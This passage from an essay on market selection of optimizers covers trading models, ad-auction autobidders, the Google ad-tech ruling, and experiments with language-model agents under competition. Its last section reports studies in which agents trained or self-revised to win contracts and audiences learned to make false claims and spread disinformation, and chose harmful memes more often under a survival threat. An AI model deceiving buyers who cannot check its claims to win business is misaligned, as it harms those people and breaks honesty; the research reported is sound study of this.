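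The argument also assumes that reinvested money earns as much as the money already in the business, which is often untrue in high-frequency trading. Winning one of the London races described earlier brings in about two pounds on average, however much money the winner has, and firms also limit the positions they take. A firm that needs $20 million to run a quoting strategy might earn $10 million a year from it, and no more if it had $40 million. If two firms like this differ only in that one owner takes out the $10 million each year and the other leaves it in, their strategies still earn the same.

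The figures from Baron and colleagues fit a business with such a ceiling. In the trading firms' public filings, a year's trading revenue was at least 60 percent of capital. Even if costs took half of that, a firm that could keep reinvesting its profits at the remaining 30 percent return would almost triple its capital in four years. Yet average revenue among the Swedish high-frequency traders showed no trend from 2010 to 2014. This is suggestive at best, since the firms may have chosen to pay out their profits.

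The limit applies to one strategy in one market, and a firm might use profits it cannot reinvest there to enter a new market, buy the next microwave link before its rivals do, or survive a bad month. The reinvestment argument is therefore weak for a single quoting program but stronger for the firm that owns it, or for an investor who can hold more shares without moving their price much.

### Overconfident and spiteful traders

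Several economists have built models in which traders who trade more aggressively than a sensible profit maximizer survive or even win. In 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. These traders underestimate the risk of individual assets, so they take more risk and earn higher returns on average. The economists argued that most of these traders do badly, but a lucky few grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share of all wealth.

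The betting example shows what is wrong with this. If every bettor has its own series of bets, the 20 percent stakers average $40 billion each, far more than the 10 percent stakers, but a typical 20 percent staker ends up with $87. With an infinite number of 20 percent stakers, the lucky ones would always keep the group ahead. Blume and Easley prove that in any finite group every such trader's share of wealth eventually falls to zero, and so does the group's, though a very large group could stay ahead for a long time first. They also object that prices in the 1991 model don't respond to what the traders do, so overconfident traders never push prices to a point where better-informed traders can profit from them.

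David Hirshleifer and Guo Ying Luo offered a different explanation in 2001. Investors who need cash, or who trade on rumor, push prices away from what assets are worth. Betting against them is profitable but risky, so rational traders limit their bets, while overconfident traders bet more and earn more. In this model each type of trader multiplies according to its recent profits, and overconfident traders always remain a substantial part of the population. Blume and Easley are skeptical of this kind of model, because such models rarely explain why a type should spread according to its profits.

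Neither of these models depends on the overconfident trader influencing its rivals, but in others the advantage comes entirely from that influence. Albert Kyle and Albert Wang showed in 1997 that an overconfident fund manager can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational. They compare the situation to two firms choosing how much of the same product to sell. Alexandros Benos found a similar advantage in 1998.

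Suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units the two firms sell, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both maximize profit, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. Now suppose one firm is certain to sell 45 because its manager is overconfident, and everyone knows it. The other firm does best by cutting its sales to 22.5. The price falls to 32.5, and the overconfident firm earns about 1,013 while its rival earns about 506.

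The advantage comes from commitment. Once the rival has cut back to 22.5, the first firm would earn more by reducing its own sales to 33.75. But if the rival expected this reduction, it wouldn't cut back so far, and both firms would end up selling 30 again. The first firm gains because it doesn't search for its best action at that point. A crude program with a fixed instruction to sell 45 units would do as well as an overconfident manager, provided the rival believed the instruction wouldn't change. If both firms commit to 45, the price falls to 10 and neither makes a profit.

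Mark Schaffer's 1989 model shows how spite, or giving up profit to hurt a rival, can help a firm survive. If one firm sells 45 units while its rival keeps selling 30, the price falls to 25, and the firm earns 675 while its rival earns 450. It has given up 225 to reduce its rival's profit by 450. A firm that cared only about its own profit would not do this, but if survival depends on being ahead, the spiteful firm survives and the profit maximizer fails.

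Both results require market power. With hundreds of small firms, one firm's extra sales hardly affect the price, so those sales neither hurt a rival nor make it cut back. High-frequency trading may be concentrated enough for such effects, since six firms won 82 percent of the London races. But the firms in these models divide a market, whereas a race for a stale quote has a single winner. These models are the best theoretical support for the idea that competition favors aggressive traders, and in them the aggressive trader beats one that already wants as much profit as possible. A spiteful firm may also have a limited aim, if it only wants to stay ahead.

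### Why profit maximizers may go bankrupt

In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner questioned whether profit-maximizing firms survive at all. In their model, investors own the firms and decide each period how much of the earnings to leave in the business and how much to take out as dividends. Maximizing profit means maximizing the expected total of dividends, with later dividends counting for less. According to Blume and Easley, this policy puts an upper limit on a firm's cash. A long enough run of losses will bankrupt any firm starting from that limit, and such a run is practically certain to come eventually.

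Suppose a firm has $5 million in cash and each year gains $1 million with probability 0.6 or loses $1 million with probability 0.4. If its owners withdraw everything above $5 million, the firm will certainly fail eventually, after about 74 years on average. If they withdraw nothing, the chance that it ever fails is only 13 percent. Owners who prefer to have money sooner may still be right to make the withdrawals, because once the reserve is large, adding to it protects the firm only slightly and delays their dividends.

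Dutta and Radner concluded that if new firms follow varied enough policies, then after a long time practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximize profits. The survivors keep more cash than their owners' interests would justify. A firm can do this even if its owners don't want to accumulate wealth without end. If the owners of the firm in the example were content with $100,000 a year, half its average earnings, its reserve would tend to grow and it would have a better than 60 percent chance of never going bankrupt.

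## What decides success among automated bidders in ad auctions?

A trading firm can judge its programs by the profit they earn. An advertiser spends money to get results such as clicks, sign-ups or sales, and has to decide what those are worth. Two autobidders can therefore compete for the same ad slots while their owners measure success differently.

### One problem, two objectives

Aggarwal and colleagues put the value maximizer and the utility maximizer into one formula:

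$$\max \sum_j \left(x_j v_j - \lambda p_j\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j \le B, \qquad \sum_j x_j v_j \ge \tau \sum_j p_j$$

As before, *v* is the value of winning auction *j*, *x* indicates whether the bidder wins it, *p* is the payment, *B* is the budget and *τ* is the return-on-spend target. *λ* is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the bidder puts on a dollar of cost relative to a dollar of value. The bidder is a utility maximizer at *λ* = 1 and a value maximizer at *λ* = 0, where cost matters only because of the budget and the return-on-spend target.

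Suppose two slots are for sale in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Slot A is worth $10 to an advertiser, and the best rival bid is $4. Slot B is worth $6, and the best rival bid is $9.

| Bidder | Slots won | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximizer | A | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| Value maximizer, target of 1 | A and B | $16 | $13 | $3 |
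| Value maximizer, target of 1.5 | A | $10 | $4 | $6 |

The value maximizer with a target of 1 pays $3 more for slot B than the slot is worth. It can do so because slot A was cheap enough that the two slots together still return $1.23 for each dollar spent. A target of 1.5 or a budget of $10 would have kept it from buying slot B.

The value maximizer gets twice as many slots as the utility maximizer and 60 percent more value, but half the surplus, so which one did better depends on the measure. Ranking by auctions won would put the utility maximizer last, although its owner has more money to reinvest.

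The value maximizer is only bidding high when it offers more than $9 for something worth $6, though this also makes it look more aggressive. Both programs have open-ended aims, and neither has to search harder than the other. They differ in *λ*. In this example, a bidder with a *λ* below two-thirds would buy slot B at $9, and one with a higher *λ* wouldn't.

### Advertisers set the limits and platforms run the search

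On many platforms, an advertiser cannot choose how hard its bidder optimizes. In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang describe markets where the platform provides the autobidders, predicts what each slot is worth to each advertiser and writes the auction rules. In these markets, only the platform has the data and computing power to bid optimally, and advertisers state their objectives and limits. Two advertisers competing for the same slot may therefore be running the same program with different settings.

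Competition cannot select for a trait that doesn't vary. If every bidder on a platform uses the same optimizer, differences in success must come from budgets, targets, data and the advertisers' own businesses. How hard bidders optimize can vary more where outside companies supply them, as on the open web.

The advertiser's target can matter more than anything the autobidder does. If a shop counts each sale at its full price but keeps only 40 cents of every dollar after paying for the goods, it needs a target of 2.5, or $2.50 in sales per dollar of advertising, to break even on its ads. With a target of 2, it spends $100 to make $200 in sales, keeps $80 and loses $20, however well the autobidder finds the best slots.

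Value maximizers have become common for reasons that may have little to do with winning. A utility maximizer needs values in money, which many advertisers find hard to supply, as Aggarwal and colleagues note. Sellers may also prefer value maximizers. In the example, the seller collects $13 from the value maximizer with a target of 1. If a utility maximizer replaced it, that bidder would bid only $6 for slot B, the rival would win the slot for between $6 and $9, and the seller would collect between $10 and $13.

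*The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions* (Balseiro, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes value maximization as an increasingly prevalent objective in ad markets. It also proves that if advertisers keep either their values or their targets private, but not both, a seller can collect as much revenue from value maximizers as if it knew both, but can never do so with utility maximizers. Most of the paper's five authors worked only at Google Research, so Google, which offers many of these objectives, had studied which of them bring in more revenue. That doesn't show that Google chose them for that reason.

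### How much can a harder search gain?

In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. The problem is therefore which slots to buy at the prices that rivals have set. A value maximizer should start with the slots that give the most value per dollar and continue until its budget runs out or its average return falls to the target. It can buy exactly that set by multiplying all its values by one constant. In the notation above, the formula from Aggarwal and colleagues for a value maximizer with only a return target is

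$$b_j = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) v_j$$

The first part, 1/*τ*, is the highest bid at which a slot meets the target on its own. The second part lets the bidder bid higher and use its savings on cheap slots to cover expensive ones, as the value maximizer did with slot B. *α* is the extra value the bidder would gain if it could exceed its permitted spending by one dollar.

The right constant depends on auctions that have not happened yet, so the program has to estimate it and make corrections. Balseiro and Gur analyzed a simple way to do this in 2019 for a utility maximizer with a budget. The program bids *v*/(1 + *α*), starts with *α* at zero, and after each auction makes the change

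$$\alpha_{j+1} = \max\left(\alpha_j + \eta\left(p_j - \frac{B}{m}\right),\ 0\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of auctions and *η* is a small step size. (Aggarwal and colleagues print the correction with the opposite sign, which would raise bids after overspending.) Suppose the budget is $100 for 1,000 auctions, or 10 cents an auction, and the step size is 0.03. Paying 25 cents for a slot raises *α* by 0.0045, which slightly lowers later bids. Losing an auction lowers *α* by 0.003, unless *α* is already zero.

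This rule takes almost no computing and does nearly as well as possible. Researchers judge such rules by their regret, the shortfall from what the bidder would have achieved had it known every value and price in advance. If values and prices keep coming from the same distribution, this rule's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. Over a million auctions, the bidder loses about as much as a thousand auctions are worth, or 0.1 percent of the total, give or take a constant factor, so a more elaborate program could gain little.

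Poor bidding software can still lose a lot. Balseiro and others found in 2023 that a bidder may perform badly and break its limits if separate systems manage its budget and its return target without coordination. A version with minimal coordination did about as well as a fully coordinated one. Performance guarantees also depend on a fairly stable market. If prices can change arbitrarily, no program can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result.

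Regret is calculated with rivals' bids held fixed, so it leaves out one possible reward for harder optimization. Li and Tang show that an autobidder in a second-price market can gain by changing what its rivals pay. If the utility maximizer bid $8.90 for slot B instead of $6, it would still lose the slot, but the rival would pay at least $8.90. A rival with a budget or a return target would then have to bid less elsewhere, perhaps on slots that the utility maximizer wants. This resembles the spiteful firm in the previous section, except that here the bidder can raise its own profit. Limiting each bidder to one multiplier does not prevent this. With a multiplier of about 1.48, the utility maximizer would bid $8.90 for slot B and still win slot A for $4.

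### Bidding less to earn more

Bidders have more to work out in a first-price auction because the winner pays its own bid. A utility maximizer that bids the full value of a slot therefore gains nothing by winning it. Bidding below that value, which the industry calls bid shading, raises the gain from each win but makes wins rarer.

Suppose a slot is worth $10 and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10. A bid of *b* dollars wins with probability *b*/10, so the expected surplus is

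$$(10 - b)\,\frac{b}{10}$$

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | $0 |
| $8 | 80% | $1.60 |
| $6 | 60% | $2.40 |
| $5 | 50% | $2.50 |
| $3 | 30% | $2.10 |

A bidder who always offers $10 wins twice as often as one who offers $5, but earns nothing. High bids are therefore a poor measure of competitiveness. A bidder also doesn't need to find the best bid exactly, because offering $6 instead of $5 gives up only 4 percent of the best possible surplus.

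Knowing what rivals bid matters more. If the highest rival bid instead lies between $6 and $8, a bidder who keeps offering $5 never wins. Its best offer is $8, which always wins and earns $2.

Value maximizers can gain from shading too. If slots A and B were for sale in first-price auctions, a value maximizer with a target of 1 and a single multiplier could win only slot A. To win slot B, it would have to bid more than one and a half times its value on both slots, paying $24 for slots worth $16. A program that chose each bid separately could win both for $13 by offering just over $4 for slot A and just over $9 for slot B. A more capable optimizer does better here, provided it can predict the rival bids.

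Better algorithms also make more difference in learning how to bid. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, a standard method that treats each possible bid as a separate option to try has a shortfall, or regret, that grows as the two-thirds power of the number of auctions. Methods that exploit the structure of a first-price auction reduce this to roughly the square root. Over a million auctions, again ignoring constant factors, the shortfall falls from about 10,000 auctions' worth to 1,000, a gain of less than 1 percent of the total.

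Li and Tang report that the single multiplier remains popular even in first-price auctions. If a platform requires everyone to use it there, advertisers have no incentive to misstate their targets, and Li and Tang argue that this requirement serves the platform's interests. So a platform may deliberately keep its customers' bidders from optimizing as hard as they could. First-price rules are also not universal. In 2021 Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games to first price but left those for search and shopping unchanged.

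### What conversion data are worth

An autobidder bids a multiple of the predicted value of showing an ad, and that prediction depends on records of who bought after seeing an ad. Suppose a sale is worth $50 to a shop. Among 1,000 people about to see an ad, half will buy with a probability of 2 percent and half with a probability of 0.2 percent. Showing the ad to someone in the first group is worth $1, and to someone in the second group 10 cents. A bidder needs good records to tell the groups apart. Without them, it values everyone at the average, 55 cents.

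If other advertisers bid 40 cents for each view, a utility maximizer with good data buys 500 views and earns $300, while one without data buys all 1,000 and earns $150. If the two also compete with each other, the informed bidder wins all the valuable views, paying 55 cents each and earning $225. The uninformed bidder wins the rest, paying 40 cents for views worth 10 cents, and loses $150. Both use the same formula, which is the best one available in this auction for the values they have.

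Several studies have measured what advertisers lose when they have less data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du reported in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020) that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral targeting sold for 52 percent less on an exchange than comparable ads shown to people who had not. In an experiment on Meta's platforms, Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues estimated that a typical advertiser would pay about a third more to gain each additional customer if the system could not use data on what people did outside Meta's apps. They also found some evidence that small advertisers would be hurt most.

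Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied how the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, affected a company that serves online travel sites. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5 percent, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. Advertisers came to value those consumers more on average, which made up for part of the loss.

These studies show that data matter to advertisers as a group, but they are weaker evidence about which advertiser beats another. If every bidder loses the same records, they all bid less, the price falls too, and nobody necessarily drops behind a rival. The example suggests that large differences appear when one bidder has records that another lacks.

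### Budgets, scale and deadlines

A larger budget buys more slots but usually a lower return on each dollar. In the second-price example, the first $4 buys $10 of value and the next $9 buys only $6. A small advertiser that is good at finding cheap slots can therefore earn more per dollar than a large one. A trading program's earnings add directly to its capital, but an advertising budget comes from whatever the advertiser sells.

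Larger advertisers can predict their sales more accurately. A shop that has made 25 sales through its ads can estimate its sales rate to within about 20 percent, and one that has made 2,500 to within about 2 percent. The platform reduces the small shop's disadvantage because, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, it can train its prediction models on many advertisers over long periods. The small shop then benefits from what the platform has learned from large ones, but the pooled data also gives the platform a large advantage over any rival seller of bidding software.

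Speed matters least, because a bidder on the open web only has to meet the exchange's deadline, usually about 100 milliseconds. The deadline does limit how much a program can compute for each view, so a company may have to shrink or simplify a large prediction model before using it. The heavier computation, training the model and tuning the multiplier, happens beforehand.

### Google's access to its own auctions

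A bidder can also win because it has more information about the auction than its rivals, or because the seller has to offer it better terms. Google is the best documented example. Its ad server, DFP, picks the ad that fills a publisher's slot. Its exchange, AdX, auctions slots, and its AdWords tool buys them for advertisers. In April 2025, Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied the two products together.

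Her opinion on remedies, unsealed on September 16, 2026, bars three practices in sales outside direct deals between publishers and advertisers, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. First Look let AdX buy a slot before other exchanges could compete for it. Last Look let AdX see the price to beat before making its final offer. Unified Pricing Rules kept publishers from setting a higher minimum price on AdX than on other exchanges.

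In the bid-shading example, Last Look would roughly double the bidder's average surplus. The best rival bid was equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10, and the best possible blind bid earned $2.50 on average. A bidder who sees the rival's bid can offer a cent more whenever that total is below $10, and earns about $5 on average. A blind bidder could not have matched this by improving its forecasting or search, because $2.50 was already the most it could earn on average.

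The Unified Pricing Rules also seem to have been valuable to Google. An expert for the government side estimated that ending them would by itself cut AdX's fee from 20 percent of the sale price to about 16.6 percent, close to what rival exchanges charge. If that is right, part of Google's earnings came from rules it imposed on publishers.

None of this shows how much privileged access contributed to Google's success. The judge declined to order a breakup partly because precedent required a "significant causal connection" between the unlawful conduct and the monopoly, and the government had not shown one. She also pointed to lawful causes, such as the advertiser demand that AdWords attracts. Like a biologist studying correlated traits, she had trouble separating the causes, because Google had the access, the customers, the data and the engineers all at once. The court had also rejected a separate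 claim about advertiser ad networks. The case did not measure whether advertisers who bid through Google got better returns.

The Department of Justice (2026), whose press release presents the ruling as a victory, says the court prohibited Google's "self-preferencing bidding behavior". Google also promised during the case that AdWords would not bid in a discriminatory way that harms advertisers and publishers. Under the order, AdX must send its bids to rival ad servers on the same terms as to Google's own. It must also send them to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from many exchanges. Publishers will receive data on AdX's bids, including losing ones. For each ad served, Google must also give them a file listing the candidate prices, any adjustments to them and the reason the winner won. A researcher with access to these files could check how often the highest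 bid lost, and why.

Who makes the final decision in an auction is also still disputed. Prebid has run auctions and sent the results to Google's ad server, which then picks the ad. AdExchanger's *The Auction Flip* reports that in October 2026 Prebid proposed the reverse, with Google's auction feeding into Prebid's.

The changes have not yet taken effect. They are to begin 60 days after the judge enters a final judgment and last six years, instead of the 15 that the government wanted, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. In early October the two sides still disagreed about how long Google should have to comply and who should monitor it, according to Koenig (2026), *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*. In mid-November they were working through the final judgment, and Google intended to appeal the ruling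 that it broke the law, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Google also plans to ask a New York court to delay a private trial over the same business, scheduled for April, according to Perlman (2026), *Google Will Seek To Pause Ad Tech Case For DOJ Appeal*.

The US court and the European Commission disagree about whether new rules are enough. The Commission thinks only selling part of the business would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026). If the order takes effect, it will change Google's access but leave its software, data and engineers largely unchanged. If AdX's share of sales then fell, that would be better evidence of what access was worth than anything now available.

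### Who drops an autobidder, and on what measure?

Competition selects among autobidders only if somebody notices that one does worse and replaces it with a better one. An advertiser can change its target or objective, move its budget to another platform, or stop advertising. The platform can change the program for everyone overnight. These decisions rest on different measures, and none of them has to track the surplus that the bidder produces.

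An advertiser usually sees the sales figures the platform reports, which may include sales that would have happened without the ads. Suppose one autobidder spends $1,000 and is credited with $5,000 of sales, but the shop would have made $4,500 of them without any ads. A rival program spends the same and is credited with $3,000 of sales, of which the shop would have made $1,000 anyway. The first program has the higher reported return, 5 against 3, but it added only $500 of sales, while the second added $2,000. Advertisers who choose by reported return would keep the worse program, and a program that optimizes harder for that return could become very good at finding people who were about to buy anyway.

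The platform can also affect results without changing the bidder. Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* mentions that the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2026, alleging that it secretly inflated prices in its search-ad auctions. Amazon strongly disputes this. If the allegation were true, advertisers there would have seen worse returns whatever their software did, and someone comparing platforms might have blamed the autobidder.

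Platforms and advertisers commonly compare versions of a bidder with A/B tests, which run each version in a different set of auctions. Li and Tang show that these tests are biased in second-price markets because the same rivals bid in both sets. Suppose an advertiser tests a stricter return target in half of its auctions. It bids less there, so a rival that wins those slots pays less for them. The rival can then bid more and still meet its own return target, so it raises its bids everywhere, including in the half where the advertiser kept its old target. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the new target with the rival's response to it.

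Li and Tang prove that an advertiser can end up with more value by tightening its target. Its lower bids save one rival money, that rival bids more against a third bidder, the third bidder has to cut back, and the third bidder's slots become cheaper for the first advertiser. They don't establish how often this happens. They also show that finding even an approximately stable outcome in such a market is, in general, believed to be computationally intractable. First-price auctions largely avoid these problems, so tests there are probably more trustworthy.

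There is little public field evidence on advertisers switching bidding objectives. Li and Tang wrote in 2024 that autobidders with return targets had the largest market share in many parts of the world. That shows that advertisers adopted them, but not whether adopters outperformed other advertisers or which ones went back to setting their own bids. A useful study would follow advertisers from before they changed objective, count those that abandoned the new one, and measure profits instead of reported sales.

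Company-wide results are even harder to interpret. In November 2026, The Trade Desk, the largest independent provider of bidding software for advertisers, reported third-quarter revenue of $736 million, down about 0.5 percent from a year earlier after years of double-digit growth. The company had invested heavily in AI for its bidding platform. Digiday links the slowdown to competition from Amazon, changing relationships with ad agencies and the growing use of AI to automate media buying. Advertisers may have moved their budgets because a rival's program bid better, but they could as easily have moved them because of Amazon's data on what people buy, its prices or an agency's recommendation.

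Bidding improvements spread mostly within platforms. When a platform's engineer finds a better way to set multipliers, every customer's bidder can get it at once, so none gains an advantage over the others there. The change may still attract advertisers from elsewhere, and it may also raise the platform's revenue. Either would give the platform a reason to keep it. The platform might never release a version that made advertisers slightly better off but lowered its revenue.

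## What happens when AI agents are put under market competition?

Advertisers on one platform often use the same bidding program, so competition there can't select between programs. Researchers can avoid this by building their own markets, where they decide how the competitors differ and what earns money. In several recent experiments, the competitors are AI agents, which are programs that use a language model such as Claude or GPT to decide what to do or say.

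### Twenty agents selling arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues wanted a concrete example to add to the mostly abstract warnings that AI systems might evolve in harmful ways, so they built a market for answers to arithmetic problems. Its 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

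Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the only charge was a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, the only charge was one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors with some variation. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not plan to survive.

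The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a control that had no payments.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In each round, the control replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents, so any change came from the rewriting or from chance. Accuracy still rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. With only ten runs this could be luck, but Claude may also tend to write prompts that ask for more careful work. The control also had more rewrites than the market that fined errors, which replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average.

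Even so, where errors cost money, accuracy ended significantly higher than in the control. Where tokens cost money, both accuracy and token use ended significantly lower. Agents wrote more in the market that fined errors, 443 tokens against 383, but that difference could be chance.

The payment rules put the agents under strong pressure. In the market that charged for errors, an agent that was right 37 percent of the time lost 215 units a round on average, and one that was right 94 percent of the time gained 70. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round, and one that wrote 160 still lost 60, so the average agent was still heading for bankruptcy at the end. To break even, it had to answer in 100 tokens, which leaves little room for multiplying five-digit numbers. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from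 a single original agent, which never happened in the control.

The agents inherited ordinary text, so anyone can read what changed. One late prompt from the market that fined errors includes "Double-check your calculations", and one from the other market begins "You are a silent calculator".

### More search in one market, less in the other

A language model solves a problem like this mainly by writing out the steps, so the number of tokens it writes roughly measures how hard it searches. Agents that searched less did better in the market that charged for tokens, while accurate agents, and probably those that searched more, did better in the market that fined errors. Both markets used the same model, so the payment rule determined whether optimizing harder helped or hurt.

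Neither market favored agents that tried harder to make a profit. The survivors did not seek profit, because they had no information that any was available. They happened to act in profitable ways, like the travelers in Alchian's example who happened to take the road with gasoline stations.

Across all 1,751 agents, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the control, so selection did not create it, and Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the model itself. It explains why accuracy collapsed where only tokens cost money.

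Many real buyers would care about both cost and accuracy, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest charging for both as a follow-up. As a rough estimate from their figures, with the fine of 500 and a price of *c* units per token, the careful agents from the first market would earn 70 − 443*c* a round, and the terse agents from the second would earn −350 − 160*c*. The careful agents would do better as long as a token cost less than about 1.5 units. At one unit per token, they would lose 373 units a round and the terse agents 510, so both would go bankrupt unless their prompts changed to balance accuracy against length.

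The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers adjusted some settings in a pilot run. The agents did not trade, talk or set prices. The two markets differed in two rules at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that selection can produce such results, and it supports that claim well.

### Winning over an audience that cannot check

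In the arithmetic market, the researchers knew which answers were right. But sellers often have to persuade buyers who can't judge the quality of what they're buying, and two studies put language models in the seller's position.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who read two versions of each message and chose one. The researchers then trained the writing model further on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the reasons audience members gave.

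The trained models won between 50.1 and 57.5 percent of their contests against their untrained versions. People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains weren't limited to simulation. The trained and untrained versions were the same size, so the advantage must have come from the extra training. That training added both optimization and data about what the audience liked, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. The training method that also used the audience's reasons did slightly better on average.

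The models also became less truthful, despite instructions to stick to the facts. El and Zou used GPT-4o to check two models for five kinds of problem, including misrepresentation of products and disinformation, and found an increase in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 189 percent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. Llama, trained with the same method, won 52.4 percent of its contests while disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, so winning more didn't always require more disinformation.

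The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3 percent gain in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract but come from different training methods. The method that raised deceptive marketing by 14 percent, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, raised sales by 5.9 points.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for a client's contract in 50 scenarios, such as a technology project. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and a separate auditor, who compared their statements with the descriptions. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

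When their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models won 2 to 10 percent of bids before the rewriting and 20 to 48 percent after it. The share of an agent's statements that contained a false claim rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. At least 84 percent of sessions already contained a false claim before the rewriting. The agents mostly learned to mislead more often and more persuasively.

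The agents' real abilities stayed the same, so the contest rewarded the extra search for a persuasive strategy. This agrees with Chen and Tai's older simulations, in which traders that kept learning overtook most traders that followed fixed rules. But an agent that searches for ways to please a client who can't check its claims may find that false claims work.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no alternative can displace once it is common, but their experiment can't establish this. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and no population of agents competed over generations. They also compared agents steered toward honesty with agents steered toward deception. Gemini won every bid when steered toward honesty. In nine new scenarios, however, Qwen won 67 percent of bids with a strategy developed under honest steering and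 100 percent with one developed under deceptive steering.

The auditor found false claims in about 40 percent of the statements made by agents steered toward honesty. For Gemini and Kimi, it counted more than five false claims a session from these agents, compared with fewer than four from agents without steering. The comparison is therefore partly between two kinds of misleading bidder. The simulation also left out reputation, which could penalize a firm that wins contracts it can't fulfill.

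### A market where harmful choices lost money

A third study, *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), made harmful choices less rewarding. In each round, an agent read about a real event, picked one meme and chose an online community to post it in. It earned karma, a score based on simulated votes. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or false claims about a public figure. A harmful meme often had the highest potential score, but simulated moderators removed 30 percent of harmful memes. The researchers set the rewards so that harmful memes earned less on average in every event, and the agents' instructions warned that moderators might remove such posts.

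Ten agents, each running a different model, then competed in a tournament where they could see one another's scores. These are the agents that finished at the top and bottom.

| Agent | Final karma | Share of harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23% |
| Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 88% |
| Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 92% |

The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices finished in the top three places. The paper reports a correlation of 0.55 between avoiding harmful memes and earning karma, but the ten final scores imply about 0.88.

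Each agent ran on a different model, so its harmful choices may reflect how capable the model was. The two Gemma models are much smaller than Qwen3-235B, and when they played alone they were among the worst at understanding the events. In a comparison less open to this objection, Sakib and colleagues replaced the result of each harmful choice with that agent's average result from high-quality harmless memes, and found that nine of the ten agents would have earned more.

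That result depends on the removal rate the designers chose. Suppose a harmless meme earns 1,000 karma and a harmful one earns 1,300, or nothing if moderators remove it. If they remove 30 percent of harmful memes, a harmful meme earns 910 on average, less than the harmless one. If they remove 20 percent, it earns 1,040, which is more. An agent that calculated these odds correctly would switch from one meme to the other without any change in its aims. The agents that chose harmful memes in the tournament were therefore optimizing badly, so the result does not show that restraint beats hard optimization.

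Sakib and colleagues also report that agents chose a harmful meme 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent of the time otherwise, and conclude that punishment did not deter them. But the agents that choose harmful memes most often also have the most posts removed, so rounds after a removal would contain more harmful choices even if each agent's habits never changed. To test deterrence, the researchers would have to compare each agent's choices after a removal with the same agent's choices in other rounds.

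### Targets can make agents take more risks

The same study tested agents on their own under threat. In one version, each agent had to reach 50,000 karma or leave the simulation, and its instructions blamed it for earlier losses. All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 points on average. The increase was present from the start and did not build up over the rounds.

The researchers tested the parts of this pressure on three of the models. Raising the target alone increased harmful choices by 9.3 points. Adding the threat of removal from the simulation brought the increase to 29.3 points. Adding the story of earlier losses reduced it to 14.4, and adding the blame as well raised it to 17.6. The threat seems to have mattered most, but the researchers tested only three models, and the effects varied a good deal between them.

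An agent with a fixed target can be more reckless than one that maximizes its expected score, until it reaches the target. Suppose, in the example above, that an agent needs 1,200 karma in the last round. The harmless meme earns 1,000, so choosing it guarantees failure. The harmful one earns less on average but gives the agent a 70 percent chance of reaching 1,200. An agent that maximized its expected karma would choose the harmless meme.

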